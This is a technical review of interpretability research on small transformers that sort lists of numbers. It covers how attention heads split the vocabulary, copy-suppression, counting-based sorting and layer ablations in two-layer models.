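Gatmiry and colleagues found that models with wider residual streams were less likely to depend on the second attention layer. They compared 70 successfully trained models at each of several widths from 32 to 80, and the share that depended on the second layer fell below one half between widths 60 and 62. When they extended training from 60,000 to 100,000 steps, no model switched between depending on the second layer and not depending on it, though 16 of 775 stopped solving the task, 14 of them at width 32.

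Their explanation is that a wider space has more nearly perpendicular directions, so the model can distinguish numbers with smaller weights. Training starts from small weights, so it should reach such a solution more easily. The experiment only shows which solution training tends to find, so a one-layer model of width 32 might still be able to sort the same lists.

In a study of a different task, width also affected how clearly order showed up. Bhalla, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Their one-head transformers read a shuffled sequence of 6 or 8 numbers and repeatedly chose two neighbours to swap until the sequence was in order. The reward was 1 for a swap that completed the sorting and –0.001 for any other. Position is essential in this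 task because the model has to output the location of each swap.

The researchers trained 475 models with widths from 2 to 128 and measured the percentage of number pairs whose attention weights were in the right order at the last position. Chance would give 50%. For sequences of 6, this percentage rose with width and levelled off at 87% around width 30, although accuracy had already levelled off near width 6 in the longest training runs. For sequences of 8, the percentage for the accurate models levelled off at 78%, also around width 30.

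Wider embeddings might likewise give a list sorter a more regular QK circuit after its accuracy reaches 100%. One could test this by training one-layer sorters at several widths and counting the reversals in each row. The measure Bhalla and colleagues used would suit only the separator's row, where a single ranking covers all the numbers. In the other rows, a sorter that follows the rule has to break that ranking at the query.

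## How two or more heads share the sorting

In McDougall's two-head model, the heads divide the next-smallest rule between them. One head copies the numbers from about 28 to 37, and the other copies most of the rest. Urdshals and Urdshals call this vocabulary-splitting. The first head's ten numbers make up about a fifth of all outputs, so someone who examined that head alone would find most of the copying diagonal missing. Bagiński and Kolly had already remarked that models with more heads developed more complex algorithms.

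### Reading the heads together

The contributions of the heads to the logits add up, so if the model has just written $x$, the number $y$ beats another output $o$ when

$$\sum_h \sum_t a^h_t\big(\text{OV}^h[t,y] - \text{OV}^h[t,o]\big) + \big(D[x,y] - D[x,o]\big) > 0$$

This is the one-head condition with an extra sum over the heads $h$. The OV diagonals are the easiest place to start, since they show which numbers each head copies. They should share one colour scale, because separate scales can make a very weak head look as strong as the other. For each number, the researcher can then check the matching column in the QK circuit of the head that copies it.

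The next number to be written determines which head must supply it. After a 26, McDougall's smaller head must supply a 30 if that comes next, and the other head must supply a 27 if that does. Since the heads work independently, their outputs can compete.

Suppose the model has just written 20, and 22 and 30 are still to come. Each head adds 10 to the logit of a number it copies if it gives that number all its attention. The larger head attends to the 22 and adds nearly 10. If the smaller head gave all its attention to the 30, it would add 10 as well, and the model might skip the 22. The smaller head therefore has to put much of its attention elsewhere. It could score 22 above 30 even though it doesn't copy 22, or it could always leave some attention on a token with little effect on the output, such as the separator. In both cases, the head depends partly on columns that it doesn't copy.

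### How the division develops

Urdshals and Urdshals followed this division through training. On standard lists of ten numbers from 0 to 50, their baseline two-head model went through three stages:

1. **Rapid learning.** The loss falls steeply for about 100 steps, and diagonals begin to form in both OV circuits.
2. **Overlapping heads.** The diagonals are clear, but both heads copy many of the same numbers. The loss stays roughly level.
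3. **Vocabulary-splitting.** From around step 1,000, the heads divide the numbers into separate ranges, and the loss on standard lists falls further.

The QK circuits also become more regional as the heads split the vocabulary. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* reports that clear triangular blocks appear in these circuits only late in training.

Urdshals and Urdshals then trained the same kind of model on lists with small gaps. They discarded lists with large gaps from the standard set until the mean gap fell from 4.7 to 2.2, so a typical list spanned about 20 instead of 42. The heads again split the vocabulary, this time into more and narrower ranges. But head 1's ranges kept shrinking as head 2 took them over. In the end, head 2 copied every number, and head 1's OV diagonal turned negative across the whole vocabulary.

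The QK circuits of the two heads were similar by then, so head 1 lowered the logits of the same numbers that head 2 raised, which is called copy-suppression. As head 1 stopped handling its ranges, the model's loss on standard lists rose, which suggests that the model was adapting specifically to small gaps.

The stage boundaries are partly a matter of judgement. Urdshals and Urdshals set them using both changes in the training curves and visible changes in the heatmaps. They note that turning points in the curves alone would not have revealed the overlapping stage. A model trained with weight decay but without layer normalisation skipped that stage.

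### Measuring the complexity of a solution

The local learning coefficient gives a way to ask whether splitting the vocabulary makes the solution simpler. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by how much room there is around a trained set of weights. Take all nearby weights whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the minimum, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be their volume. In the simplest case, for small $\epsilon$,

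$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

and $\lambda$ is the coefficient. For a model with two weights and the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, it is 1, so halving the tolerance halves the area of acceptable weights. For the loss $w_1^2 w_2^4$, it is $1/4$, and halving the tolerance still leaves 84% of the area. The second solution is simpler in this sense, because it doesn't need such precise weights.

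The estimate comes from perturbing the trained weights with small random steps and measuring the average rise in loss, because nobody can compute this volume directly for a transformer. Urdshals and Urdshals multiply that rise by about 82 for most of their models.

In the baseline model, the coefficient rose during rapid learning, stayed level while the heads overlapped, and fell as they split the vocabulary. It also fell between steps 1,985 and 10,066 in a model trained without weight decay, whose heads split the vocabulary too, though less cleanly. Urdshals and Urdshals conclude that networks may tend towards simpler solutions even when nothing in the training explicitly rewards simplicity.

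The rank of the circuits is a less reliable guide. In the model without layer normalisation, the rank dropped sharply within the first few hundred steps, while accuracy was only 20%, about what the direct path can achieve with no information about the list. The local learning coefficient started to fall much later, when the heads began to split the vocabulary.

This doesn't prove that the split causes the fall, because the coefficient also fell slightly in the one-head model, where no split is possible. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* also reports that the size of the fall did not match the degree of specialisation, and calls the evidence for the link inconclusive. Hoogland (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, found that changes in this kind of complexity coincided with changes in the structure and behaviour of other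 transformers. That makes the link more plausible, but it too shows only that the changes happened at the same time.

Comparisons between models are even less reliable. Urdshals and Urdshals report a considerably lower coefficient for the copy-suppression model than for the baseline. But as Lau and colleagues point out, the coefficient depends on the data as well as the weights, and the two estimates used different lists and sampling settings. The definition also assumes that the model is at a minimum of the loss, which a model in training never quite reaches. Urdshals and Urdshals therefore rely more on the order of the values within a run than on the values themselves.

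### Active regions

To study how the heads sort within their ranges, Urdshals and Urdshals define active regions. An active region is a block of a head's QK circuit above the diagonal, in the columns for numbers that the head copies. If both heads copy a number, they assign it to the head with the larger diagonal entry. They then divide these blocks by the range that contains the number just written, which gives nine regions in the baseline model.

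They mark the boundaries on a heatmap, but one can also work them out from how often each region occurs in training. For lists of ten numbers from 0 to 50, the share of predictions after the first number whose answer is at most $m$ is

$$\frac{1}{9}\left(\frac{10(m+1)}{51} - P(\text{smallest} \le m)\right)$$

With $m = 4$ this is 3.3%, the published share of region 1. Continuing in the same way, the published shares fit a model in which head 1 copies 0–4, 19–31 and 46–50, while head 2 copies 5–18 and 32–45. The number ranges in this table come from that calculation, and the other figures from Urdshals and Urdshals:

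| Region | Head | Number just written | Next number | Share of predictions | Mean loss | Gradient (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0–3 | 0–4 | 3.3% | 0.039 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0–4 | 19–31 | 0.25% | 0.58 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 5–30 | 19–31 | 28.0% | 0.037 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 0–4 | 46–50 | 0 | – | –3.7 |
| 5 | 1 | 5–31 | 46–50 | 0.24% | 0.30 | –3.3 |
| 6 | 1 | 32–49 | 46–50 | 10.7% | 0.022 | 7.4 |
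| 7 | 2 | 0–17 | 5–18 | 27.0% | 0.031 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 2 | 0–18 | 32–45 | 0.41% | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 2 | 19–44 | 32–45 | 30.1% | 0.033 | 2.6 |

Head 1 supplies about 42% of these predictions and head 2 about 58%, a more even division than in McDougall's model.

The losses correspond to giving the correct number a probability of 96% to 98% in the common regions and 54% to 74% in regions 2, 5 and 8. These three regions are rare but contribute about 13% of the total loss. Region 4 is empty because only one of the 12.8 billion possible lists (0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 46, 47, 48, 49, 50) would use it.

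### The QK gradient

The last column of the table measures how steeply the scores fall from left to right. If row $i$ enters a region at column $j$ and leaves it at column $k$, the gradient of region $\mathcal{R}$ is

$$\nabla^{\mathcal{R}} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{rows}}} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{w_{i,j} - w_{i,k}}{k-j}$$

where $w$ is an entry of the QK circuit. Rows that start on the diagonal begin one column later. A positive gradient means that smaller numbers score higher, as the next-smallest rule requires. Only in the rarely used regions 4 and 5 is the order reversed.

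The raw gradients are much smaller than the slope of 1 in the worked example of the rule, but these QK circuits leave out layer normalisation, which can greatly enlarge small embeddings before the head compares them. The raw values therefore show which regions are steeper, but measuring the actual difference in attention requires running the model.

Urdshals and Urdshals calculated one number per model by averaging the gradients, weighted by how often each region occurs, and dividing by the average size of the QK weights. They trained models on lists with different mean gaps. Among the models that split the vocabulary, the product of the mean gap and this normalised gradient stayed near 0.47. Their fitted line for the product is $0.468 + 0.004 \times \text{mean gap}$, so when the typical gap doubles, the normalised gradient roughly halves. The score difference between typical neighbours in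 the sorted list therefore stays about the same, relative to the size of the weights.

The proposed explanation is that lists with small gaps need steep scores, which are easier to achieve over a narrow range, so the model divides the vocabulary into more, narrower ranges. It stops adding ranges when the nearest number gets nearly all the attention and steeper scores would barely lower the loss. Consistent with this, lists of 20 numbers produced more ranges than lists of ten.

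The argument assumes that every gap equals the mean, every row is a straight line, and all rows in a region are equally common. Urdshals and Urdshals don't expect it to hold exactly. They didn't test whether changing the gradients directly would make the model sort different gaps better. In three baseline runs with different random starts, the number of ranges varied by up to one.

Some of the agreement is also automatic. When the vocabulary grew from 52 to 202 tokens, *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* found the same number of ranges, but wider. Stretching a pattern fourfold divides its slope by four and multiplies the typical gap by about four, so their product stays the same regardless of what sorting requires. The models trained on lists of different lengths provide better evidence, because their vocabulary stayed the same while their mean gaps ranged from about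 2 to 11.

### How gap variance affects the second head

On some lists, the model hardly used its second head at all. The circuits of one head ended up orders of magnitude weaker than those of the other, which Urdshals and Urdshals call one-head sorting. Among lists with similar mean gaps, more varied gaps led first to one-head sorting, then to copy-suppression, then to vocabulary-splitting. The table shows the gap variance at which each outcome appeared:

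| Training lists | Mean gap | One-head sorting | Copy-suppression | Vocabulary-splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps drawn from a chosen range | 4.0–5.2 | 2.0–6.8 | 7.6–10.5 | 10.8–11.0 |
| Standard lists, large gaps discarded | 2.0–3.3 | 1.6 | 2.2–2.7 | 3.9–6.3 |
| Random lists of 4 to 25 numbers | 2.0–10.7 | 1.9–2.3 | – | 2.6–65.2 |

The variance can't be the whole explanation, because the thresholds differ between the rows of the table. A variance of 3.9 led to one-head sorting in the first row and vocabulary-splitting in the second. Changing the list length produced no copy-suppression. For some training sets, the outcome also depended on the random initialization, and the table gives the most common outcome.

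Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that weight decay causes the sequence. If the gaps vary little, one head can sort the lists well, and the second head lowers the loss too little to offset the penalty on large weights. Weight decay then shrinks the second head's weights until that head can no longer dominate in any range. It can still make small corrections across the whole vocabulary, as it does in copy-suppression. On even simpler lists, these corrections also lower the loss too little to offset the weight penalty, and the head stops contributing.

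The sizes of the weights fit this explanation. Urdshals and Urdshals classified the models from their circuits, without consulting the weights, and then measured the weaker head's share of the total weight size. The three outcomes fell into separate bands, so the share is a quick way to check a classification made from heatmaps. But they didn't vary the strength of the weight decay. If their explanation is right, a model trained without weight decay on lists with little variation should keep a substantial second head.

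Models move from splitting to suppression more easily than back. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained the baseline model further on small-gap lists, it developed copy-suppression, but further training on standard lists did not remove copy-suppression from the model that already had it. A head can lose its ranges gradually, but to move from suppression to splitting, its negative diagonal would have to become positive in some ranges, with no obvious benefit along the way.

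### What copy-suppression contributes

The suppressing head lowers the correct number's logit, which seems an odd way to help the model. To find out what the head does, Urdshals and Urdshals replaced its output with its average over the dataset. Accuracy didn't change, but the loss rose slightly, and the entropy of the output probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread, also rose. The head had therefore been making the model slightly more confident.

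The suppressing head's benefit must come from differences between it and the copying head, either in their attention or in their OV entries. If both heads attended identically and the suppressing head's OV circuit were a weaker negative of the copying head's, together they would act like a single head with a smaller output, and removing the suppressing head would make the model more confident.

For an invented example, suppose the copying head gives 60% of its attention to the correct number and 40% to the next one up, and adds 20 to a number's logit under full attention. The suppressing head subtracts 4 under full attention and gives 30% to the correct number and 70% to the other:

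| | Correct number | Next one up | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying head | 12.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Suppressing head | –1.2 | –2.8 | 1.6 |
| Total | 10.8 | 5.2 | 5.6 |

If all other logits are 0, the probability of the correct number rises from 98.2% to 99.5%, even though its logit falls. Comparing the two heads' attention on real lists would show whether the trained model works this way.

The name comes from *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), which studied a head in the language model GPT-2 Small. When earlier layers predict a word that is already in the text, this head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, it lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head did except this, 76.9% of its effect remained.

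The suppressing heads in GPT-2 and the sorter both have a negative OV diagonal, but they find the token to suppress in different ways. The GPT-2 head comes after the components whose prediction it corrects, so its query includes that prediction. The sorter's suppressing head is in the same layer as the copying head and has to find the next number from the same tokens.

The effect on confidence differs too. McDougall and colleagues found that the GPT-2 head reduces overconfidence. Urdshals and Urdshals propose that copy-suppression adjusts confidence to accuracy in both models, lowering it in GPT-2, which is often wrong, and raising it in a sorter that is always right. This is plausible, but the evidence from sorting comes from ablating a single model.

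In GPT-2, copy suppression also contributes to self-repair. If an ablation removes the components that predict a word, the suppressing head has nothing to suppress, and its output changes to offset part of the damage. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in one task to this effect. The effect can't occur in a one-layer attention-only sorter, because removing one head leaves the other's output unchanged. If such a model stays accurate after an ablation, the remaining parts were already sufficient.

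### Three and four heads

Urdshals and Urdshals trained a three-head model on standard lists. At first, its heads split the vocabulary into three ranges, with only a small one for the third head. Around step 5,859, the diagonal of the third head's OV circuit turned negative, and the model settled into two copying heads and one suppressing head. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* describes the third head's OV circuit as roughly a negative multiple of the sum of the other two. The change lowered the loss on small-gap lists, which the model had not trained on, but barely showed in the other measures.

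In the four-head model, three copying heads split the vocabulary between them and the fourth head suppressed. After about 87,000 steps, two of the copying heads covered similar ranges. By step 150,000, one of them copied the whole vocabulary and seemed to do most of the sorting, while the other two copying heads made small adjustments. The model had been sorting since about step 133, so stopping at step 50,000 would have given a working model with a different division of labour.

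Two-head models trained on the same standard lists split the vocabulary between their heads and showed no suppression. Whether suppression appears therefore depends on the number of heads as well as the gaps, and suppression seems to be a common role for a head not needed for copying.

Noise in the training lists produced another arrangement. Urdshals and Urdshals swapped some neighbours in the sorted half, more often when the two numbers were close. The OV circuits of the two heads became near opposites, as in copy-suppression, but their QK circuits differed. The local learning coefficient didn't fall either. Identifying copy-suppression therefore requires comparing the QK circuits as well as finding a negative diagonal.

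### When removing either head breaks the model

Gatmiry and colleagues got a very different ablation result. They trained 20 one-layer models with two heads and an MLP to sort 16 numbers from 1 to 256, then set the output of one head in each model to zero, choosing the head whose removal did less damage. All 20 models still lost most of their accuracy, even though each head was wide enough to sort the lists alone.

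The type of model may explain most of the difference. Urdshals and Urdshals removed a suppressing head, whose partner already copied every number. The lists of Gatmiry and colleagues have a gap variance of about 190, according to the formulas for random lists. Urdshals and Urdshals found vocabulary-splitting on random lists with variances that large. Removing either head from a model that splits the vocabulary should severely impair its sorting. If the baseline model lost head 1 and could no longer output that head's numbers, it could sort only lists drawn entirely from the other 28 numbers, about one list in 1,000.

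Other differences could add to the damage:

- **Replacement value.** Gatmiry and colleagues used zeros, which can do more damage than the average output that Urdshals and Urdshals used.
- **MLPs.** The MLP learned to process the combined output of both heads, so it may respond badly when one is missing.
- **Scoring.** Gatmiry and colleagues count a list as correct only if every number is right. A model that gets each of 16 numbers right 95% of the time, independently, sorts only 44% of lists.

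The OV diagonals of the 20 models would help distinguish these explanations, although the MLP makes them less informative than in an attention-only model. If the heads copy different ranges, vocabulary-splitting is enough to explain the result. If both heads copy everything, repeating the ablation with average outputs would show how much of the damage came from replacing a head's output with zeros.

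Gatmiry and colleagues found that models with up to three heads per layer needed every head in any attention layer they used. With four or eight heads per layer, removable heads became more common in the second layer.

One-layer models with two heads also sorted lists much longer than those in training, while one-head models failed. Longer lists from the same range have smaller gaps between values, so they need steeper attention scores, which would be possible if each head covered a narrower range. Vocabulary-splitting could therefore explain this result too, but testing that would require examining these models' QK circuits.

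## Recognising a model that sorts by another method

A model can sort every test list correctly without using the next-smallest rule. Qi and Zhong found a model that counts to work out which number belongs at each output position, without using the number before it. Gatmiry and colleagues found two-layer models in which the first attention layer narrows the candidates and the second selects one. Both kinds sort random lists almost perfectly, so distinguishing them from a model that follows the rule requires examining the weights, the rare errors or the effect of an intervention.

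### Why repeated numbers break the rule

If the list is 5 5 8, the next-smallest rule gives 8 straight after the first 5, so the output is missing a 5. If the head can also attend to numbers equal to the query, the model will keep writing 5 unless it also tracks how far the output has got.

Qi and Zhong describe a refinement of the rule that would fix this. Let $t$ be the last number written, $n$ the length of the list, $G$ the number of listed numbers larger than $t$, and $k$ the position of the next output, counted from 0. In the sorted list, the larger numbers fill the last $G$ places, which start at position $n-G$. The model should therefore move on to the next larger number when

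$$k \ge n-G$$

and write $t$ again otherwise. In 5 5 8, one number is larger than 5, so the model should move on at position 2. This takes a comparison between a count and a position, in addition to finding the next larger number.

### Sorting by counting

The counting method doesn't need the last number written at all. Each listed number $a$ adds $\min(0, a-x)$ to the score of every possible output $x$. This contribution is 0 for outputs up to $a$ and falls by 1 for each unit above $a$. The model then adds a term that depends on the output position and takes the $x$ with the highest total:

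$$f_k(x) = \sum_i \min(0,\, a_i - x) + \left(k+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)x$$

To see why the maximum is the right number, compare the totals of $x$ and $x+1$. Moving up by one unit gains $k+\tfrac{1}{2}$ and loses 1 for every listed number that is not larger than $x$. If $C(x)$ is the count of those numbers, then

$$f_k(x+1) - f_k(x) = k + \tfrac{1}{2} - C(x)$$

The total rises while $C(x)$ is at most $k$ and falls once $C(x)$ reaches $k+1$. It therefore peaks at the smallest $x$ that has at least $k+1$ listed numbers at or below it, which is the number at position $k$ of the sorted list. The extra half rules out ties. Repeated numbers don't change this, because $C(x)$ counts every copy.

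For the list 3, 10, the totals at a few outputs are:

| Output $x$ | 0 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of 3 | 0 | 0 | –1 | –6 | –7 | –8 |
| Contribution of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | –1 |
| Total for $k=0$ | 0 | **1.5** | 1 | –1.5 | –2 | –3.5 |
| Total for $k=1$ | 0 | 4.5 | 5 | 7.5 | **8** | 7.5 |

The number 3 has the highest total at position 0, and 10 has the highest at position 1. Statisticians find medians and other quantiles by optimising the same kind of function. For a list of $n$ numbers, $f_k$ peaks at the quantile for the fraction $(k+\tfrac{1}{2})/n$, so the middle position of an odd-length list gives the median.

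### How one attention head can count

A head that attends equally to all the listed numbers averages their rows of the OV circuit. If the row of each number $a$ has the shape $\min(0, a-x)$, the head's output is the sum in the formula, scaled down. The other term can come from the start token that opens every sequence in Qi and Zhong's format. If this token's OV row increases linearly with $x$, attention to it adds a multiple of $x$.

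Suppose that each number gets attention $w$ and the start token gets $b$. Let the numbers' rows fall by $s$ per unit and the start token's row rise by $c$ per unit. The logit of $x$ is then

$$\ell(x) = ws\left(\sum_i \min(0,\, a_i-x) + \frac{bc}{ws}\,x\right)$$

This matches the formula when

$$\frac{b}{w} = \frac{s}{c}\left(k+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The attention on the start token, relative to the attention on a single number, must therefore rise linearly with the output position. This condition doesn't depend on the length of the list, and neither does the ratio $b/w$, which depends only on the difference between two attention scores. So the same weights can work for lists of different lengths.

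The drawback is that a number that occurs once scores only $\tfrac{1}{2}ws$ higher than its two neighbours. With ten numbers in the list, $w$ is below 0.1, so a lead of 5 points requires a slope $s$ of more than 100.

### Evidence from a model without a causal mask

Qi and Zhong found this method in a one-head model without a causal mask. The model reads one to ten digits from 0 to 9, possibly with repeats, and outputs the whole sorted list at once, at the positions of the unsorted digits. The next-smallest rule isn't available because the model has no just-written number to use as a query.

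The weights match the formula in three ways. Each digit's OV row is roughly two straight lines that meet in a peak at the digit itself, with the same slopes for every digit. At nearly every position, the head attends about equally to the digits 0 to 8, whatever the query token. The attention on the start token, relative to that on the digits, rises almost linearly from the second output position to the last. This third match is the strongest evidence because the formula predicts that particular shape, while spread-out attention alone could have many causes.

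This explanation is incomplete because the term $\min(0, a-x)$ is flat below $a$, so a row with a true peak at $a$ must also contain a term that rises with $x$. Qi and Zhong account for this by saying that the rows match up to a multiple of $x$. But these multiples add up over the list, and the start token can't offset a sum that depends on the list's length. Either the rising terms are small or another token offsets them, perhaps the end marker, whose position depends on that length.

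The model departs from even attention in two ways. It attends less to the digit 9 than to the others, which does no harm because $\min(0, 9-x)$ is 0 for every possible output $x$, so the 9s add nothing to the sum. At the first output position, the head attends more to small digits and seems to select the minimum directly.

The model made no errors in initial tests. Qi and Zhong then tried a million more lists, drawn so that many contained only a few different digits, and found two that it sorted incorrectly:

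- For one 0 and seven 9s, it wrote 0, then 5, then 9s.
- For two 8s and eight 9s, it wrote one 8 and nine 9s.

The first error is hard to explain by copying, because the list contains no 5, but the counting method can explain it. At position 1, the total should rise by only half a point per unit from 0 to 9, so a slight bend in the rows can move the peak to a digit in between. Seven copies of a digit also multiply any irregularity in its row by seven. The second error is a miscount by one, where the correct 8 should have scored half a point higher than the 9.

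### A causal model that mixes two methods

Qi and Zhong also trained a causal model on lists of ten digits with repeats. Its task was easier because every list had the same length and the model was given the correct output so far. Even so, its loss after about 9,000 batches was 0.015, compared with 0.0003 for the model without a mask. It sorted 98.6% of random lists and 96.8% of the harder ones.

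In the QK circuit, attention is nearly even among the digits 0 to 4, as counting requires. Among the digits 5 to 9, the table shows a triangle above the diagonal, as in a model that follows the next-smallest rule. Qi and Zhong think, though they are not certain, that the model mixes counting with the refined rule. The triangle appeared early in training. Evenly spread attention then partly replaced it in the first rows, but replaced little of it in the later ones.

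Two of the model's published errors fit this division. Given five 1s and five 9s, it wrote the 1s correctly, then an 8 that wasn't in the list, then four 9s. The query at the error was a 1, one of the digits with even attention, and the unlisted number resembles the counting model's error. Given six 8s and four 9s, the model wrote seven 8s. The query was an 8, from the triangular part of the table, and the model moved on to the 9s too late. Two lists can't establish the mixture, but grouping a large set of errors by query digit would easily test it.

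To test whether the number just written was interfering, Qi and Zhong gave the causal model the same learned query vector at every position, so the head's attention scores couldn't depend on that number. With this restriction, the model reached 100% accuracy and a loss of about 0.0003, and its OV rows again had the straight-line shape. Its separator also took on a role similar to the start token's.

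A constant query gives the start token the same score at every step, so the dependence on $k$ can't come from the query. The position must reach the output some other way. The simplest is the direct path, where the positional embedding can add a multiple of $x$ to the logits.

The experiment proves that a causal model can sort by counting. It also supports Qi and Zhong's explanation that the unrestricted model did worse because the next-smallest rule is easier to start learning but harder to get right when numbers repeat. Without a mask, the model could learn only the method that works. The QK circuit is better evidence than this experiment of how the unrestricted model sorts, because the restriction changed what the model learned.

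Accuracy also rose, to 99.5% on random lists and 97.1% on the harder ones, when Qi and Zhong capped the loss on individual predictions at 0.02, so that training favoured good results everywhere instead of perfect ones. Keeping the cap and widening the model from 56 to 300 removed the last errors they could find. The causal mask therefore does not make the mixture inevitable, and a wider model might sort perfectly while still using both methods.

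Awasthi and Gupta found that larger models, which they trained on lists with repeats, also tended to sort by looking for the next number. During training, they alternated sorting with a simpler task. Models that practised finding a number's successor in the sorted list became much better at sorting lists longer than those in training. Models given a counting task instead, finding which of two repeated numbers occurred less often, became worse at this than models trained on sorting alone.

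### Telling the two methods apart

Putting one wrong token in the output is enough to distinguish the methods without inspecting the weights. For example, if the list is 7 5 12 3 and the separator is followed by 3 7 instead of 3 5, a model that follows the next-smallest rule should continue with 12. A model that counts should give 7, the third-smallest number, provided it ignores the numbers after the separator. Repeating this with different wrong numbers would show whether a mixed model relies on the previous number for some digits but not for others.

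| | Next-smallest rule | Counting |
|---|---|---|
| QK row | low up to the query, then a jump and a decline | nearly level for all numbers |
| OV row | high at the attended number | two straight lines that meet at the attended number |
| Output position | not needed | needed |
| Next output after 3 7 in the example | 12 | 7 |
| Same query vector at every step | fails | can still sort |
| Lists with repeats | fails | sorts |

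The OV circuit is the weakest of these tests, because copying and counting both produce a peak on the diagonal. Someone who looked only at the diagonal of a counting model could mistake it for a copying model. The values on either side of the peak are more informative, because in a counting model they keep falling at a steady rate across the whole range.

Models can also sort by methods other than these two. Bhalla and colleagues found that their models, which sort by swapping neighbours, usually chose the pair whose attention weights differed most.

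### Two layers, with or without the second

To find out which attention layers their two-layer models need, Gatmiry and colleagues removed one layer at a time and measured how many lists each model still sorted completely. Removing the first layer reduced every model's accuracy to zero. Removing the second caused no loss of accuracy in one group of models, which they call single-stage, and reduced accuracy to nearly zero in the other group, which they call two-stage.

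Single-stage models use a weaker form of the next-smallest rule. Attention in the first layer usually peaks on the next number but is spread over about 3.6 candidates. Gatmiry and colleagues suspect that the MLPs and the unembedding choose among these candidates. The second attention layer almost never attends to the number that these models output.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) used a different method that shows more closely what an MLP can do with such a shortlist. They rewrote trained transformers as programs in RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror attention and MLPs. They first translated every interaction in the model into a line of code, then removed lines and simplified the rest for as long as the program still gave the model's answers on at least 90% of inputs.

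A sorting model with one layer, one head and an MLP was reduced to four lines of code and a final softmax. The head attends to numbers slightly above the query, giving the most weight to the smallest of them. The MLP then produces an output that clearly favours the largest component of this mixture. If no larger number is left, attention spreads out over the sequence, and the MLP produces a token that ends the output. The full procedure reproduced the model's complete output on 90% of lists, so it leaves some of the behaviour unexplained.

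Huang and colleagues repeated this with ten random starts and got the same set of connections every time, with only two slightly different programs. Their result supports the division of labour that Gatmiry and colleagues propose, but it can't fully explain the single-stage models. An MLP that always picks the largest component would be wrong whenever the largest attention weight falls on the wrong number. The single-stage models often get these cases right, so something after the attention layer must also favour the smaller candidates.

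### An upper bound from the first layer

Attention is sharper in two-stage models, especially in the second layer. At average gaps, the second layer finds the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, compared with 86% for the first. Gatmiry and colleagues propose that the first layer helps the second by giving it an upper bound on the answer.

Suppose the model has just written 250, with 258, 265 and 340 still to come, and the first layer attends to 265 by mistake. If the second layer then searches only the numbers above 250 and up to 265, it has just two candidates to rank, 258 and 265. If the first layer had attended to 258, only one candidate would remain. A mistake in the first layer therefore does no harm as long as the number it picks is too large and the second layer ranks the remaining candidates correctly.

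To test the idea, Gatmiry and colleagues wrote the second layer's attention score as a function of four tokens:

$$s(z, x, t, y) = q(z, x) \cdot k(t, y)$$

Here $z$ is the number just written, $t$ is the key token, and $x$ and $y$ are the tokens that the first layer attended to from the positions of $z$ and $t$, respectively. The score changed strongly with $x$ but hardly with $y$, and it was high for keys between $z$ and $x$. The bound $x$ therefore comes from the query side, and a plain QK circuit for the second layer would not show it.

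The researchers then fixed the current number at 250, forced the first layer to attend to chosen tokens, and recorded which key the second layer favoured, averaged over 23 models. The favoured key usually lay between 250 and the chosen token. It rose with the chosen token but levelled off near 300, however far away that token was. Bounds that distant were probably very rare in training. When they split the first layer's attention among two, three or four tokens, the favoured key followed the smallest of them more closely than their average. This is useful for sorting because the smallest candidate is the most likely to be correct.

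The pattern failed when the chosen token was very close to 250, and tokens are that close together in long, crowded lists. The test also shows only that the second layer responds to an imposed bound. It doesn't measure how much the bound contributes to accuracy on ordinary lists, and Gatmiry and colleagues present the mechanism as a hypothesis.

The information travels through the first MLP. In 13 of 15 two-stage models, accuracy fell by at most 0.05% when the second attention layer received only that MLP's output. The other two models, both with numbers up to 1,024, also used other information. In 17 two-stage models, the researchers deleted the first head's output from the residual stream after the MLP had received it, and on average 99.9% of predictions stayed the same. Multiplying the first head's OV circuit straight through to the logits would therefore describe a route that these models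 hardly use.

In the two-layer models that Awasthi and Gupta examined, the computation is split between the layers differently. They compared the residual stream at each step with the embedding and unembedding vectors of all the numbers. At the separator, the residual stream already matched the minimum after the first attention layer. At the position of a written number, the first layer mostly copied that number, and the successor appeared only after the second attention layer. Gatmiry and colleagues see a resemblance to their own two-stage solution, but a copy of the current number provides no upper bound.

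### Removing and redirecting attention at different gaps

The two layers' roles depend on the gap, so an average over all predictions hides what each layer contributes. When Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer from two-stage models and looked only at gaps of 1, most of the models still predicted every number correctly. The results were less uniform when broken down by current number, in a range up to 512. At a gap of 1, accuracy without the second layer was poor for small numbers and approached 100% only above about 250. At a gap of 10 it levelled off near 70%, and at a gap of 50 it stayed close to zero throughout.

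Removal can do unrelated damage, so the researchers also redirected attention. In one intervention, they made the first layer attend to a chosen token but kept the change from reaching the second attention layer, so the change could affect the output only by other routes. In the other, they made the second layer attend to the chosen token. They counted how often the model then output that token.

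With lists of 32 numbers up to 512, redirecting the second layer worked in nearly all cases at medium and large gaps. Redirecting the first layer worked at small gaps, much less often at a gap of 10, and almost never at 20. At a gap of 1, the success of both interventions varied widely between models, and on about 20% of inputs either one worked on its own. So either layer can determine the output for some close numbers, while the second layer alone determines it for distant ones.

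The first layer's attention weights also suggest that the layers specialise by gap. As the gap grows, more of that layer's attention goes to the separator and to numbers already written, none of which can be the answer. Together, the three kinds of evidence make a strong case for this specialisation. A single overall figure for a layer's importance would therefore be misleading, since a two-stage model that loses all its accuracy on complete lists may still get every gap of 1 right.

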